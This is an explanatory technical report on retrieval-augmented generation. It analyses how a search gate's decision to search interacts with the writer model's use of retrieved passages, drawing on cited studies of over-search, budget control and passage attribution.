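# When the decision to search and the writing of the answer work against each other in AI systems

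## The two parts of a question-answering system and how their combination can fail

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers a question by generating text from patterns it learned in training and stores in its parameters. What it can answer this way is its *stored knowledge*. This knowledge stops where training ended, has gaps, and leaves out things like a company's private files. Many question-answering systems therefore search a collection of documents for passages and add them to the model's input before it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

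The *search gate* is the part of a question-answering system that decides whether to search, search again or stop. The *writer* produces the final answer from the question and the *retrieved text*, which is the passages that a search returned. Both parts can work exactly as designed and still together produce a result nobody intended, such as a confident answer to a question that has no answer.

### One question through the system

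*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a hard question: when did the people who captured Malakoff come to the region where Philipsburg lies? The gate first either sends the question straight to the writer or calls for a search. A model could probably answer the paper's easy example, "Paris is the capital of what?", from stored knowledge alone. The Malakoff question takes four steps of reasoning by the paper's count, so the gate should call for a search. The steps are roughly to find who captured Malakoff, which territory Philipsburg belongs to, what region that territory is in, and when those people arrived there.

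The search compares a query with the passages in the collection and returns the closest matches. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation", describes a system that searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network had already turned every passage into a vector (a long list of numbers), and another did the same for the question. The system then picked the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector.

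The gate then decides whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. In this example it probably isn't, since one search may show only who captured Malakoff, so the gate should call for another search with a new query. Once the gate stops searching, the writer either answers or abstains. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines *abstention* as any response that deliberately withholds a direct answer, including "I don't know", a request for clarification, or partial information that doesn't commit to an answer.

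The writer can give answers that are not in the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. A search changes the mix of material the writer works from, and whether this helps depends on both the writer and the search.

### Who makes the gate's decision

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that the question of who decides the order of the steps applies to every stage of these systems. There are three common arrangements.

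In a fixed pipeline the designer has decided in advance, and the system searches for every question. The 2020 system worked like this. In one of its two versions, it computed the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ is one of the $k$ best-matching passages, $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight that the search gives to that passage, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the writer produces $y$ from the question and the passage together. The sum runs over passages only. It has no term for an answer written without one, so there is no gate to speak of. Training raised a single number, the probability of the correct answer, by adjusting the writer and the query side of the search together.

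A separate gate is a component placed in front of the writer, which may be an off-the-shelf model. The gate in Adaptive-RAG is a small language model that sorts questions into three classes: answer without searching, search once, or search several times. Jeong and colleagues labelled the training questions automatically, by running all three strategies on each question and choosing the simplest one that answered it correctly. Where all three failed, they assigned one search to questions from single-step datasets and several searches to questions from multi-step ones.

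The remaining option is to have one model play both roles. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to emit a special marker when it should retrieve, and further markers that grade the passages and its own text. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let the model write a query between two markers. The surrounding software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues until it gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions. The gate in such a system is a role the model plays at certain points in its own output, so it can't be removed as a separate component.

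RAG, introduced in 2020, searched for every question. In 2023 Asai and colleagues objected that fetching a fixed number of passages regardless of need can make responses worse, and proposed Self-RAG instead. Adaptive-RAG followed in 2024, motivated largely by saving computation, since users may mostly ask simple questions. Meanwhile, other researchers prompted models to mix reasoning with search, or fine-tuned them on examples of good search behaviour. Fine-tuning often needs high-quality demonstrations, which, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out, are hard to produce at scale. Since early 2025, search agents such as Search-R1 and *ReSearch* (2025) have been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model is scored on its final answer and sees no worked examples of the intermediate steps.

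### What it means for a component to have a payoff

A part's *payoff* is the score that training or tuning raises. In Search-R1, the score depends on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, and not on the number of searches. "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer unless it happens to be the reference answer. Calling this score the model's payoff means that training adjusted the parameters to raise the average score, which made behaviour that raises it more common. It does not imply that the model has wishes or feelings.

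Other parts have different payoffs. The payoff for the gate in Adaptive-RAG is agreement with the labels described above. A gate that searches whenever an uncertainty score passes a threshold has a payoff in a looser sense, which is whatever the developer used to choose the threshold. An off-the-shelf writer keeps the payoff from its earlier training, which the developer of the combined system may know little about.

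Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the textbook definition of a payoff, a function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices. Their survey covers interacting language-model agents in general, and this report extends the definition to a search gate and a writer. Because the payoff depends on both players' choices, the same decision to search can score well with one writer and badly with another.

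### Which failures count as joint failures

Let $g$ be the gate's choice and $w$ the writer's choice. The pair $(g, w)$ is the *joint outcome*. When both parts work as built, a joint outcome is a failure of the combination if it gives neither part its highest payoff, or if a single controller choosing both $g$ and $w$ would reject it.

The controller needs an objective. *SoK* (2026), a survey of search agents, writes one down for a system with one policy $\pi$ in charge:

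$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y, y^*) - \lambda \sum_{t} C(a_t)\Big]$$

$R$ scores the answer $y$ against an ideal answer $y^*$, $C(a_t)$ measures the time, tokens and quota of calls to outside services that step $t$ uses, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily $C$ counts. Changing $\lambda$ can change which outcome is best, so whether a joint outcome counts as a failure depends partly on the value someone chooses for $\lambda$.

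The condition about the parts' own payoffs is quite loose. Suppose a gate scores highest with no search and a writer scores highest after three searches. One search gives neither part its highest score but might still be a decent compromise for the user. When an outcome is best for neither part, it is worth checking against the controller's objective to see whether a better one was available.

Xie and colleagues give the example of asking who will be president of the United States in 2075. A base model replies that no one knows. A model with a search tool works out what to look up, runs up costs and may end by naming somebody. If abstaining is the ideal answer, a controller that decided both whether to search and what to answer would give the base model's reply without searching. The worse result can occur even if nothing is broken, because the search may have returned reasonable pages about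 elections, and a writer whose training rewarded only definite answers would tend to produce one.

Some faults lie in one part alone, as when a search engine returns nothing because its index is down or a writer garbles a clear passage. Someone can find and repair such a fault without knowing much about the other part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for sorting wrong answers by cause, using the example of a system that wrongly tells an officer that burst-geyser damage is covered. The rule uses two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer. Low recall points to retrieval, while adequate recall with low faithfulness points to the writer. If both scores are adequate, the reference answer or the judge is wrong, and a person should review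 the case. On 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause, the rule identified that cause 91% of the time.

That rule is useful for faults in one part, but it has no category for joint failures. For the 2075 question, no passage contains the name, so recall is low and the rule assigns the error to retrieval. An engineer following it would try to improve an index that could never have held the answer. The *harm rate* in *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) comes closer to measuring joint failure. It is the share of questions that the writer answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. On each of those questions, the same writer would have answered correctly if the gate had not searched. The harm rate doesn't show whether it is better to make the gate search less or to make the writer handle retrieved passages better, and often either would work.

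### Where joint failures come from

One source of failure is that the two parts are rewarded for different things. A gate tuned to keep search costs down skips a search, and a writer rewarded for complete answers guesses the missing information. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) discusses earlier work on a similar problem in choosing passages, a "preference gap" in which the passages a retriever ranks highest are not necessarily those that lead to the best answer. In Hao and colleagues' terms, the payoffs are misaligned, meaning that raising one player's reward does not necessarily raise the welfare of the whole system.

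Parts rewarded for the same outcome can also fail if they don't coordinate. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answerable question needs a search, and that both parts get a point whenever the system answers correctly or rightly abstains. The system would work if the gate searched only for answerable questions and the writer answered whenever it had retrieved text and abstained otherwise. It would also work if the gate searched for every question and the writer checked the passages and abstained when they didn't support an answer. But if the gate searches for every question and the writer answers whenever it has text, the system never abstains.

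Training the parts on a shared score encourages them to work together, though perhaps only weakly. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives several cooperating agents, including the writer, the same score, which is the word overlap between the final answer and the reference. Tang and colleagues point out that a reward computed only from the final answer cannot show which searches were useful. *TRIO* (2026) addresses coordination more directly by training one agent, which judges whether the evidence is sufficient, to take account of how the others behave.

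The last source of failure is replacing one of the parts. A gate trained on a strong writer's successes learns that certain questions need no search. If a developer then swaps in a cheaper writer to save money, the gate keeps skipping searches that the new writer needs. Gates like Adaptive-RAG's are vulnerable to this because their labels record what particular models got right. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that a trained decision of this sort fits one model and one corpus, so changing either makes it less reliable.

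In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, Song, Long and Chang (2026) trained a reranker (a component that reorders the passages found by a search and keeps the best few) together with a writer built on Llama-3-Instruct 8B, then swapped the parts for untrained versions. On Natural Questions, the trained reranker raised accuracy by 2.7 points over a stock reranker when paired with the trained writer, but lowered it by about 0.75 points when paired with the untrained writer. On three other datasets, the gains were larger with the trained writer (0.2 to 2.2 points) than with the untrained one (0.0 to 0.4). With writers from other systems, the reranker brought marginal gains and occasional losses. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, and a reranker chooses among passages, whereas a gate chooses whether to search at all. Still,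 a single measure of this reranker's quality would not predict its effect in a new system.

When one model both decides whether to search and writes the answer, the two roles share every parameter but can still have different training targets. The retrieval markers in Self-RAG came from a critic model that had learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgements of whether outside documents would help, which is not quite the same as whether Self-RAG's own model would answer better with them. There is also some evidence that a model decides differently depending on what else it has to produce. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) had models decide which of a user's preferences to apply to a request, either as a separate task or followed by the response in the same output. The decisions were worse when a response had to follow. In eleven of twelve test conditions, there were more wrong decisions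 that the response carried out than right decisions that it failed to follow. These results apply to search decisions only by analogy, but they are a reason not to assume that using one model for both roles will coordinate them.

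## How the search gate decides, and why the right decision depends on the writer

A search is worth its cost if it makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. Write $p_w(x,0)$ for the probability that writer $w$ answers question $x$ correctly without a search, and $p_w(x,1)$ for the probability that it does so with one. If a search costs $c$, the gate should search when

$$p_w(x,1) - p_w(x,0) > c$$

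This is a simple case of the value of information in decision theory. It also follows from the controller's objective in the previous section if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and $c$ is $\lambda C$, the weighted cost of the search. If $c$ is 0.10, ten searches are worth running if they add more than one correct answer in total. Abstaining must count as correct when it is the right response, because search can also make a system stop abstaining.

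The left-hand side is the chance that searching corrects an answer that would have been wrong, minus the chance that it spoils one that would have been right. The harm rate in *Know Before You Fetch* counts only the spoiled answers. At a cost of 0.10, a harm rate of 5% is tolerable if searching corrects 30% of answers, but not if it corrects 6%.

A search can be worthwhile only if $p_w(x,0)$ is below $1-c$, because no probability exceeds 1. If the penalty for searching, $c$, is 0.10, the gate can safely skip the search for any question that the writer would get right more than 90% of the time without it. For every other question, the gate also needs a rough estimate of how well the writer would do with the retrieved text, and many gates have none.

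### One gate with two writers

Take two writers facing the same kind of question, with the same search engine and a search cost of 0.10. The numbers are invented.

| | Correct without search | Correct with search | Change | Net of search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Writer B | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Writer B might be a larger model that can already answer most of the questions but is easily misled by a passage about the wrong person. A gate tuned on writer A correctly learns to search for these questions. If a developer then connects that gate to writer B, every 1,000 questions produce 50 fewer correct answers, and at a cost of 0.10 each, the 1,000 searches are equivalent to losing another 100. A gate tuned on writer B never searches for these questions, so connecting it to writer A leaves A at 0.55 and gives up the net gain of 0.20.

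With the right gate for each writer, both systems score 0.75. Writer A gets 0.85 minus 0.10 with search, and writer B gets 0.75 without it. But a developer who compared the writers with search always on would prefer A, by 0.75 to 0.60, and one who compared them with search off would prefer B, by 0.75 to 0.55. So a developer can't rank the writers without knowing which gate they will have.

Writer B loses 5 points even when searching is free, so cheaper searches wouldn't solve its problem. They could make it worse, since a developer who sees the price fall may lower the gate's threshold. But writer B's figures are averages, and a search would probably help it answer some questions. A gate that could identify those questions would do better than one that never searches.

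### What the gate can observe

A gate has no access to either probability before it decides, so it relies on proxies. One common proxy is the model's uncertainty, and a simple way to measure it is to sample several answers to the same question and check how often they agree. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach. It estimates what a model knows using a consistency-based method and what it calls absolute estimation, then trains the model to use the estimates when deciding whether to call a tool. The paper reports a significant drop in unnecessary tool use.

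This kind of uncertainty helps estimate $p_w(x,0)$ but is of very little use for estimating $p_w(x,1)$. Suppose a gate searches whenever the chance of a correct answer from stored knowledge is below 0.80. It will search when writer A's chance is 0.55, which is right, and when writer B's is 0.75, which is wrong, even though it estimates both chances perfectly. A threshold of 0.65 happens to give the right decision for both, but it would fail for a third writer that starts at 0.55 and handles passages as badly as B does. Agreement between samples can also mislead, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

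A trained classifier can do better in principle. If its training labels come from running the writer both with and without search, they carry information about the writer's chance of answering correctly in each case. The gate in Adaptive-RAG works roughly like this, although its labels record the simplest strategy that succeeded and include no explicit penalty for searching.

Agents like Search-R1 learn when to search only from the scores of their final answers. According to *AdaSearch* (2025), this leaves the reasoning behind the decision whether to search implicit and hard for users to interpret, which matters in high-stakes settings such as finance. If training also penalises each search, a model can raise its score by packing more into each query or by skipping searches it needs. *AdaSearch* also objects to judging a gate by its number of searches, because the count mixes necessary searches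 with unnecessary ones. For example, two gates could each search for half of all questions and have none of those questions in common.

### What developers tell their customers

The main commercial assistants leave the decision to the model. OpenAI tells developers that once they switch on web search, the model can choose whether to search based on the content of the prompt. Its general guide to tools adds that the model will typically search when a prompt asks for information from after its training cutoff, and that developers can control this behaviour with the `tool_choice` setting. Microsoft's *Web search* guide gives a similar account, but adds that the developer's configuration also influences the decision. Anthropic's *Web search tool* page, in a version from September 2025, also said that Claude decides when to search.

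The training cutoff is a sensible cue, since $p_w(x,0)$ is low for anything later unless the model can guess. It isn't a complete rule, because the 2075 question also falls after the cutoff and a search doesn't help answer it. These accounts describe who decides and what kind of prompt leads to a search, but they don't give a cost or a threshold that a developer could compare with the formula.

Developers have more control over the number of searches. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting caps it, and the tool returns an error if Claude tries to exceed the limit. Anthropic says simple factual lookups usually take one to three searches, while research that compares several things may take ten or more. A cap of three would therefore suit the lookups but cut many of the comparisons short. The cap limits what a question can cost, but it doesn't ensure that each search is worthwhile.

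According to Anthropic, newer versions of the same tool also let Claude write and run code that filters search results before they enter the model's context. Filtering changes $p_w(x,1)$ because the writer now reads different text. A gate tuned before the change may search too little or too much, even though neither the gate nor the writer has changed.

### How often agents search at the wrong time

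*Over-search* is searching when it does not improve the answer, and *under-search* is failing to search when it would. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both in two search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, using versions their developers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The test questions came from four datasets that require several steps of reasoning: 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

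The study defines over-search and under-search for individual steps. A search step is over-search if the agent could have derived the step's answer from stored knowledge and earlier steps. A step without a search is under-search if its answer is wrong.

To apply these definitions, Wu and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, split each agent's output into steps. For every search step, they cut off the output just before it and told the agent to answer from its own knowledge. If QwQ-32B judged the new answer equivalent to the one the agent had reached by searching, they counted the step as over-search. For steps without a search, they asked a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, for a reference answer and counted every mismatch as under-search.

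By this measure, Search-R1 could have avoided 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher 20.2%. Errors in the other direction were more frequent. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of the steps where it did not search, and Search-R1 in 34%. When R1-Searcher answered a question without searching at all, its error rate rose above 72%.

Wu and colleagues describe avoidable searches as ones where the agent could have answered correctly without searching, but they test only whether the answers with and without the search agree. If both answers are wrong in the same way, the search still counts as avoidable. This is a fairly minor problem, because a search that leaves a wrong answer unchanged uses resources without improving the answer. A more serious problem is that the test doesn't count searches that replace a right answer with a wrong one, because the two answers differ. The 27.7% therefore leaves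 out the most harmful searches. The under-search rates are probably too high, since some of the wrong answers came from bad reasoning or from questions where a search would have found nothing useful.

The study also includes a cruder check that doesn't rely on a model as judge. Bamboogle and MuSiQue specify the number of reasoning steps for each question. Search-R1 ran more searches than that for 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and 40.8% of Bamboogle questions, compared with 10.6% and 6.4% for R1-Searcher. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 got about 17% of the questions right when it ran extra searches and 31% when the number of searches matched the number of steps. The extra searches may not have caused the lower accuracy, because an agent is likely to keep searching when a question is hard or the first results are poor.

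### Confidence in the search query

Wu and colleagues trace these failures to uncertainty about what the model knows. As evidence, they generated five responses to each question with four versions of Search-R1 based on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. The researchers measured confidence by the lowest probability of any token in a response's search queries, then compared the more confident responses with the less confident ones. Across the four models and four datasets, the more confident group was more accurate in ten of the sixteen comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. The largest gap was on Bamboogle, where the more confident group scored 12.5% and the less confident group 6.3%.

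The pattern is consistent, but the measure is somewhat indirect. A low-probability token may mean that the model was unsure whether to search, or just that it could have worded the query in several ways. Either way, the token's probability doesn't measure how much the search would improve the answer.

Their remedy uses the same measure in training. It modifies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group average. In the modified version, β-GRPO, a correct response that includes searches receives Search-R1's ordinary reward of 1 only if its confidence exceeds a threshold β, which the researchers set at 0.4. A correct response without searches still receives 1.

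The researchers started from the trained 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 and continued training it with each reward. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference averaged 34.4% with β-GRPO, 30.9% with the ordinary reward, and 30.3% for the original Search-R1. Under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7% of the steps without a search, while over-search fell only from 21.1% to 19.9% of search steps. This difference makes sense because the new reward discourages hesitant searches but doesn't penalize confident ones, even when the agent already knows what it is looking up.

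In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country the football club Sul América is in. The model trained with the ordinary reward tried to reason from memory and never gave a definite answer. The β-GRPO model searched, with a confidence of 0.99, and answered Brazil.

Training from scratch with the confidence reward kept the model from learning to search effectively. The same model decides when to search and writes the answer, and the training changed all of its behaviour, so some of the gain may come from better writing. Testing this would require pairing the new gate with the old writer.

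### Labels from paired runs

The most direct way to find out whether a search helps is to run the system with and without it. Kim (2026) used this method to build training labels in *When Should LLMs Search?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Kim ran the model on each question once with search forbidden and once with search forced, and a judge decided whether each run succeeded. Kim labeled a question NO_SEARCH if the model succeeded without search, SEARCH if it succeeded only with search, and UNSOLVED if neither run succeeded.

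Kim illustrates the first two with a pair of questions. A model asked for Lothrop Stoddard's occupation may get it wrong from memory, while a search identifies him as a writer and journalist. A model asked for the capital of Georgia can notice the ambiguity without a search and ask whether the user means the country or the US state, but with a search it may settle on Tbilisi or Atlanta too early.

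Kim then trained two small models on the labels, first by imitation and then by preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. In a third kind of run, the model was free to search or not, and Kim compared its choices with the labels using macro-F1. This measure combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label, then averages the scores so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. Gemma E2B's score rose from 0.7082 to 0.8235, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.7053 to 0.8365. Gemma mostly learned to avoid unnecessary searches, while Qwen also learned to search more often when a search was needed.

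The same procedure corrected different faults in the two models, which is encouraging because a blanket instruction to search less would have suited only one of them. However, these scores measure agreement with the labels, and only on questions where the paired runs identified a right choice. They exclude the UNSOLVED questions, which Kim attributes to a mixture of causes, including the model's capacity, the retrieval budget and poor use of evidence. A one-point gain in macro-F1 also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra correct answers.

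Like Adaptive-RAG's labels, these labels hold only for the writer that produced them. If the probabilities in the two-writer example are treated as shares of a large set of questions, writer A succeeds without search on 55% of them and writer B on 75%. At least 20% of the questions must therefore have the label NO_SEARCH for B and some other label for A. A gate that learned A's labels perfectly would still be wrong about many of these questions when it worked with B. The labels also depend on the search engine and the judge. Even when one model is both gate and writer, fine-tuning it on the labels may change how well it answers, so some labels can become outdated during that training.

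Chance is also a problem, because a model that samples its output may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) studies systems that choose which of several models should answer a question, and finds that labels from a single response are noisy. It instead rephrases each question in several ways and samples several responses to each. Systems trained on the resulting labels chose between models more reliably.

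The same difficulty should affect search labels. Suppose that writer A has a 0.55 chance of answering a given question without a search and a 0.85 chance with one, and that the two runs are independent. The run without search succeeds 55% of the time, and the label is then NO_SEARCH whatever happens in the other run. The label is SEARCH only when the first run fails and the second succeeds, which happens with probability $0.45 \times 0.85$, or about 38%. The remaining 7% or so of labels are UNSOLVED. Under the formula, searching is the better choice, with a net gain of 0.20, yet a single pair of runs most often produces the label NO_SEARCH. With enough repeated runs, a developer could estimate the two probabilities and apply the formula directly, though this multiplies the computation needed to make the labels.

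### When to stop searching

After each search, the gate decides again whether to search, with more text and less of the budget left. Applying the formula to one search at a time can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a question needs two facts, each search finds one of them, and the chance of a correct answer stays at 0.20 until the writer has both, when it rises to 0.80. If the formula deducts 0.10 per search, the first search looks like a loss of 0.10 because the chance is still 0.20 after it, but the two searches together produce a net gain of 0.40. The Malakoff question from the previous section is of this type.

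Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, designed a gate for this situation. It works under two fixed limits, one on calls to the search tool and one on the tokens the model generates. At each step it chooses between searching, breaking the question into smaller ones, and answering. It gives each action $k$ that it can still afford a score,

$$r_t(k) = \frac{\max\{0,\ \hat{\Delta}_t(k) + \Psi_t(k) - \Pi_t(k; b_t)\}}{d_t(k; b_t) + \epsilon}$$

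Here $\hat{\Delta}_t(k)$ estimates how much progress the action would bring, based on a critic's assessment of the work so far. $\Psi_t(k)$ adjusts this estimate for the structure of the problem, such as a missing link between two facts, a search that keeps repeating itself, or a risk of answering too soon. $\Pi_t(k; b_t)$ penalizes further searching when the remaining budget $b_t$ is tight. The denominator scales the result by what the action is likely to use up, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

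Fixed checks can then adjust the scores. One requires a minimum number of searches for questions with several parts, which helps with the two-fact problem above. The gate takes the action with the highest adjusted score. It normally stops searching when that action is to answer, but it must also stop when the budget runs out.

This differs from the simple formula in two ways. The score is a hand-built estimate that is not claimed to be a probability. Also, the penalty for searching acts as a $c$ that rises as fewer searches remain, because using the last search now means giving up the chance to use it later.

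Fang and colleagues tested the gate on the four multi-step datasets that Wu and colleagues used, at four budgets ranging from one search and 100 tokens to three searches and 500 tokens. A system that exceeded either limit failed the question. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, the gate beat Search-o1, an earlier search agent, in all 16 combinations of dataset and budget. It beat BAVT, the tree-search method it builds on, in 15, and BATS, a budget-aware agent, in 10. The gains were largest when the budget was small.

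The budget penalty mattered most. With Qwen3-32B and a budget of two searches and 300 tokens, removing the penalty lowered the full method's average F1 score (here the word overlap between the answer and the reference) from about 0.52 to about 0.38, slightly below BAVT's. The exact size of the gains is less certain, because on HotpotQA the full method beat BAVT by about 15% in this test but by 5.7% in another that the paper describes as using the same setting.

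A larger budget did not always help. On Bamboogle, the full system's F1 score fell from 0.60 with two searches and 300 tokens to 0.56 with three searches and 500 tokens. The researchers suggest that the extra budget can lead to redundant searches and a noisier final answer. The method was also faster than BAVT, averaging 15.2 seconds per question compared with 20.9, in part because it skipped steps that were unlikely to be useful.

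The results varied with the underlying model. Gains were smaller in some cases with GPT-5.4-Mini, and competing methods did better in several of the higher-budget tests with Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers attribute the narrower gap to stronger models needing a controller less. But because the gate's formula uses fixed coefficients, one would also expect this result if the best time to stop searching depends on the writer.

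*Towards Budget-Aware Agents* tested whether five frontier models could keep track of their own budgets. It stopped runs at every point and asked the same agent to predict how much more of the budget it would use and whether it would finish. The tasks included question answering with Search-R1's setup. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at predicting their budgets, so a developer can't assume that a better writer will also know when to stop searching. Training can improve the predictions, though, and even a simple rule that used them to stop runs early proved useful.

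## How the writer uses, ignores or is misled by retrieved text

In the previous section's example, writer B answered fewer questions correctly with search than without it. This can happen even when the search works well, because a writer can ignore what the search returns.

The software puts the passages and the question into one prompt, usually with the best match first, and the writer produces its answer one token at a time. Each token's probability depends on the question, every passage, the answer so far, and the model's parameters, which hold its stored knowledge. An ordinary writer has no separate step for choosing between conflicting sources, so when passages disagree with stored knowledge or with each other, they all still influence the answer.

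*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict. A retrieved passage can contradict the model's stored knowledge, two passages can contradict each other, or stored knowledge can be inconsistent, so that the model's answer changes with the wording of the question. Researchers looking for the parts of a model that settle the first kind found some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that mostly promote the passage and others that mostly promote stored knowledge. But according to the same paper, heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one may not reliably steer the model.

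### Relevant passages that don't contain the answer

A search ranks passages by how well they match the question, but a passage can match well without containing the answer. *RAG-E* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who was the screenwriter for May?" All ten passages the search returned were about the 2002 horror film *May*, but most were reviews, plot summary or box-office figures. The first passage credited Lucky McKee with writing and directing the film, and the writer used that passage to answer correctly.

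In another of their examples, the question was who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The search matched the words "ancient time" and returned passages about the pharaoh Amenhotep II, association football and Emily Dickinson. The writer said that none of the passages helped and named William Blake from stored knowledge.

Passages that lack the answer vary in how much harm they do. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages didn't make answers worse, but distracting ones, which seem related to the question, did. *MUDDLE* (2026) likewise notes that the harm depends on how the text relates to the query, and that some off-topic documents can even help. A better search engine doesn't remove this danger, because the wrong passages it returns tend to look more like real answers than a weak engine's do.

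### Which passages influence the answer

Randl and colleagues measured how much each passage contributed to an answer. Their setup had no gate to decide whether to search, so every question led to a search. The writer first answered with all the passages in the prompt. They then removed different combinations of passages and checked how the probability of that answer changed.

Their measure is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If $D$ is the set of retrieved passages, the influence of passage $d_i$ on the answer's $j$th token $t_j$ is

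$$\beta_{i,j} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{d_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\Big[\Pr(t_j \mid S \cup \{d_i\}) - \Pr(t_j \mid S)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the token's probability from adding passage $d_i$ to a subset $S$ of the other passages. The fraction weights each subset so that the sum averages this change over every possible order of adding the passages.

Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.20 with neither of two passages, 0.60 with only passage A, 0.30 with only passage B, and 0.80 with both. Passage A adds 0.40 if it arrives first and 0.50 if it arrives second, so its influence is the average, 0.45. Passage B adds 0.10 if it arrives first and 0.20 if it arrives second, so its influence is 0.15. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.60. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, so the researchers estimated the values from a sample.

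The study tested two writers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with ten passages per question. One dataset was TREC CAsT 2019, a set of conversational questions with about 39 million texts to search. The other was FoodSafeSum, a private collection of 124,000 food-safety documents with 133 test topics. The writers are unlikely to have seen this collection in training.

They counted two kinds of failure. *Wasted retrieval* means the passage the search ranked first is not among the three that most influenced the answer. *Noise distraction* means the passage that most influenced the answer is not among the three the search ranked highest.

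| Writer and dataset | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, FoodSafeSum | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama, FoodSafeSum | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Gemma, TREC CAsT | 51.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama, TREC CAsT | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| Random order (calculated) | 70% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures for domain-specific questions are averages over the two writers, which ignored the top passage 60% of the time and relied mainly on a lower-ranked one 57% of the time. The last row, which is not from the paper, is the rate expected by chance, since a random ordering of ten passages would put any given one outside the first three 70% of the time. On food safety, the search's ranking was almost no better than chance at predicting which passages Gemma would use, and somewhat better than chance for Llama.

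These rates measure disagreement, and the writer may be correct. In a separate check of the search components on TREC, the top passage was relevant for only 70% to 72% of questions. Near-copies also complicate the food-safety results, because a writer can use the fourth copy of a regulation just as easily as the first. Removing duplicates slightly reduced wasted retrieval for both writers but increased noise distraction, from 65.9% to 71.4% for Gemma and from 48.1% to 49.6% for Llama. If a writer can already answer the question without the passages, they all have little influence, and ranking them by influence means little.

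### A measure of agreement

The two failure rates use a fixed cutoff of three passages. To compare the whole rankings, Randl and colleagues defined the Weighted Attribution-Relevance Gap, or WARG:

$$\mathrm{WARG}(p) = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R^{\text{ret}}_{1:d} \cap R^{\text{gen}}_{1:d}|}{d}$$

$R^{\text{ret}}$ is the search's ranking of the $k$ passages, and $R^{\text{gen}}$ is their order by influence on the answer. For each depth $d$, the fraction is the share of passages that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. The number $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight declines down the list. At $p = 0.5$, half the weight falls on whether the two lists rank the same passage first.

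A higher WARG means less agreement. At $p = 0.5$, the score on FoodSafeSum was 0.813 for Gemma and 0.665 for Llama. A random ordering of ten passages would average about 0.80, so Gemma was again at chance level. Scores at different values of $p$ are hard to compare because the sum stops at ten passages, so perfect agreement gives almost 0 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.35 at $p = 0.9$.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the passages in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled them, Llama's noise distraction on TREC CAsT rose from 49.1% to 68.8%, close to the random figure. Their prompt described the passages to the writers as being in order of relevance, which was no longer true after shuffling. The researchers also saw a preference for early passages in a small test without that instruction. But in a revised version of the paper, which adds a Qwen model and other datasets, influence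 spread evenly across positions after shuffling, so it's unclear how general this preference is.

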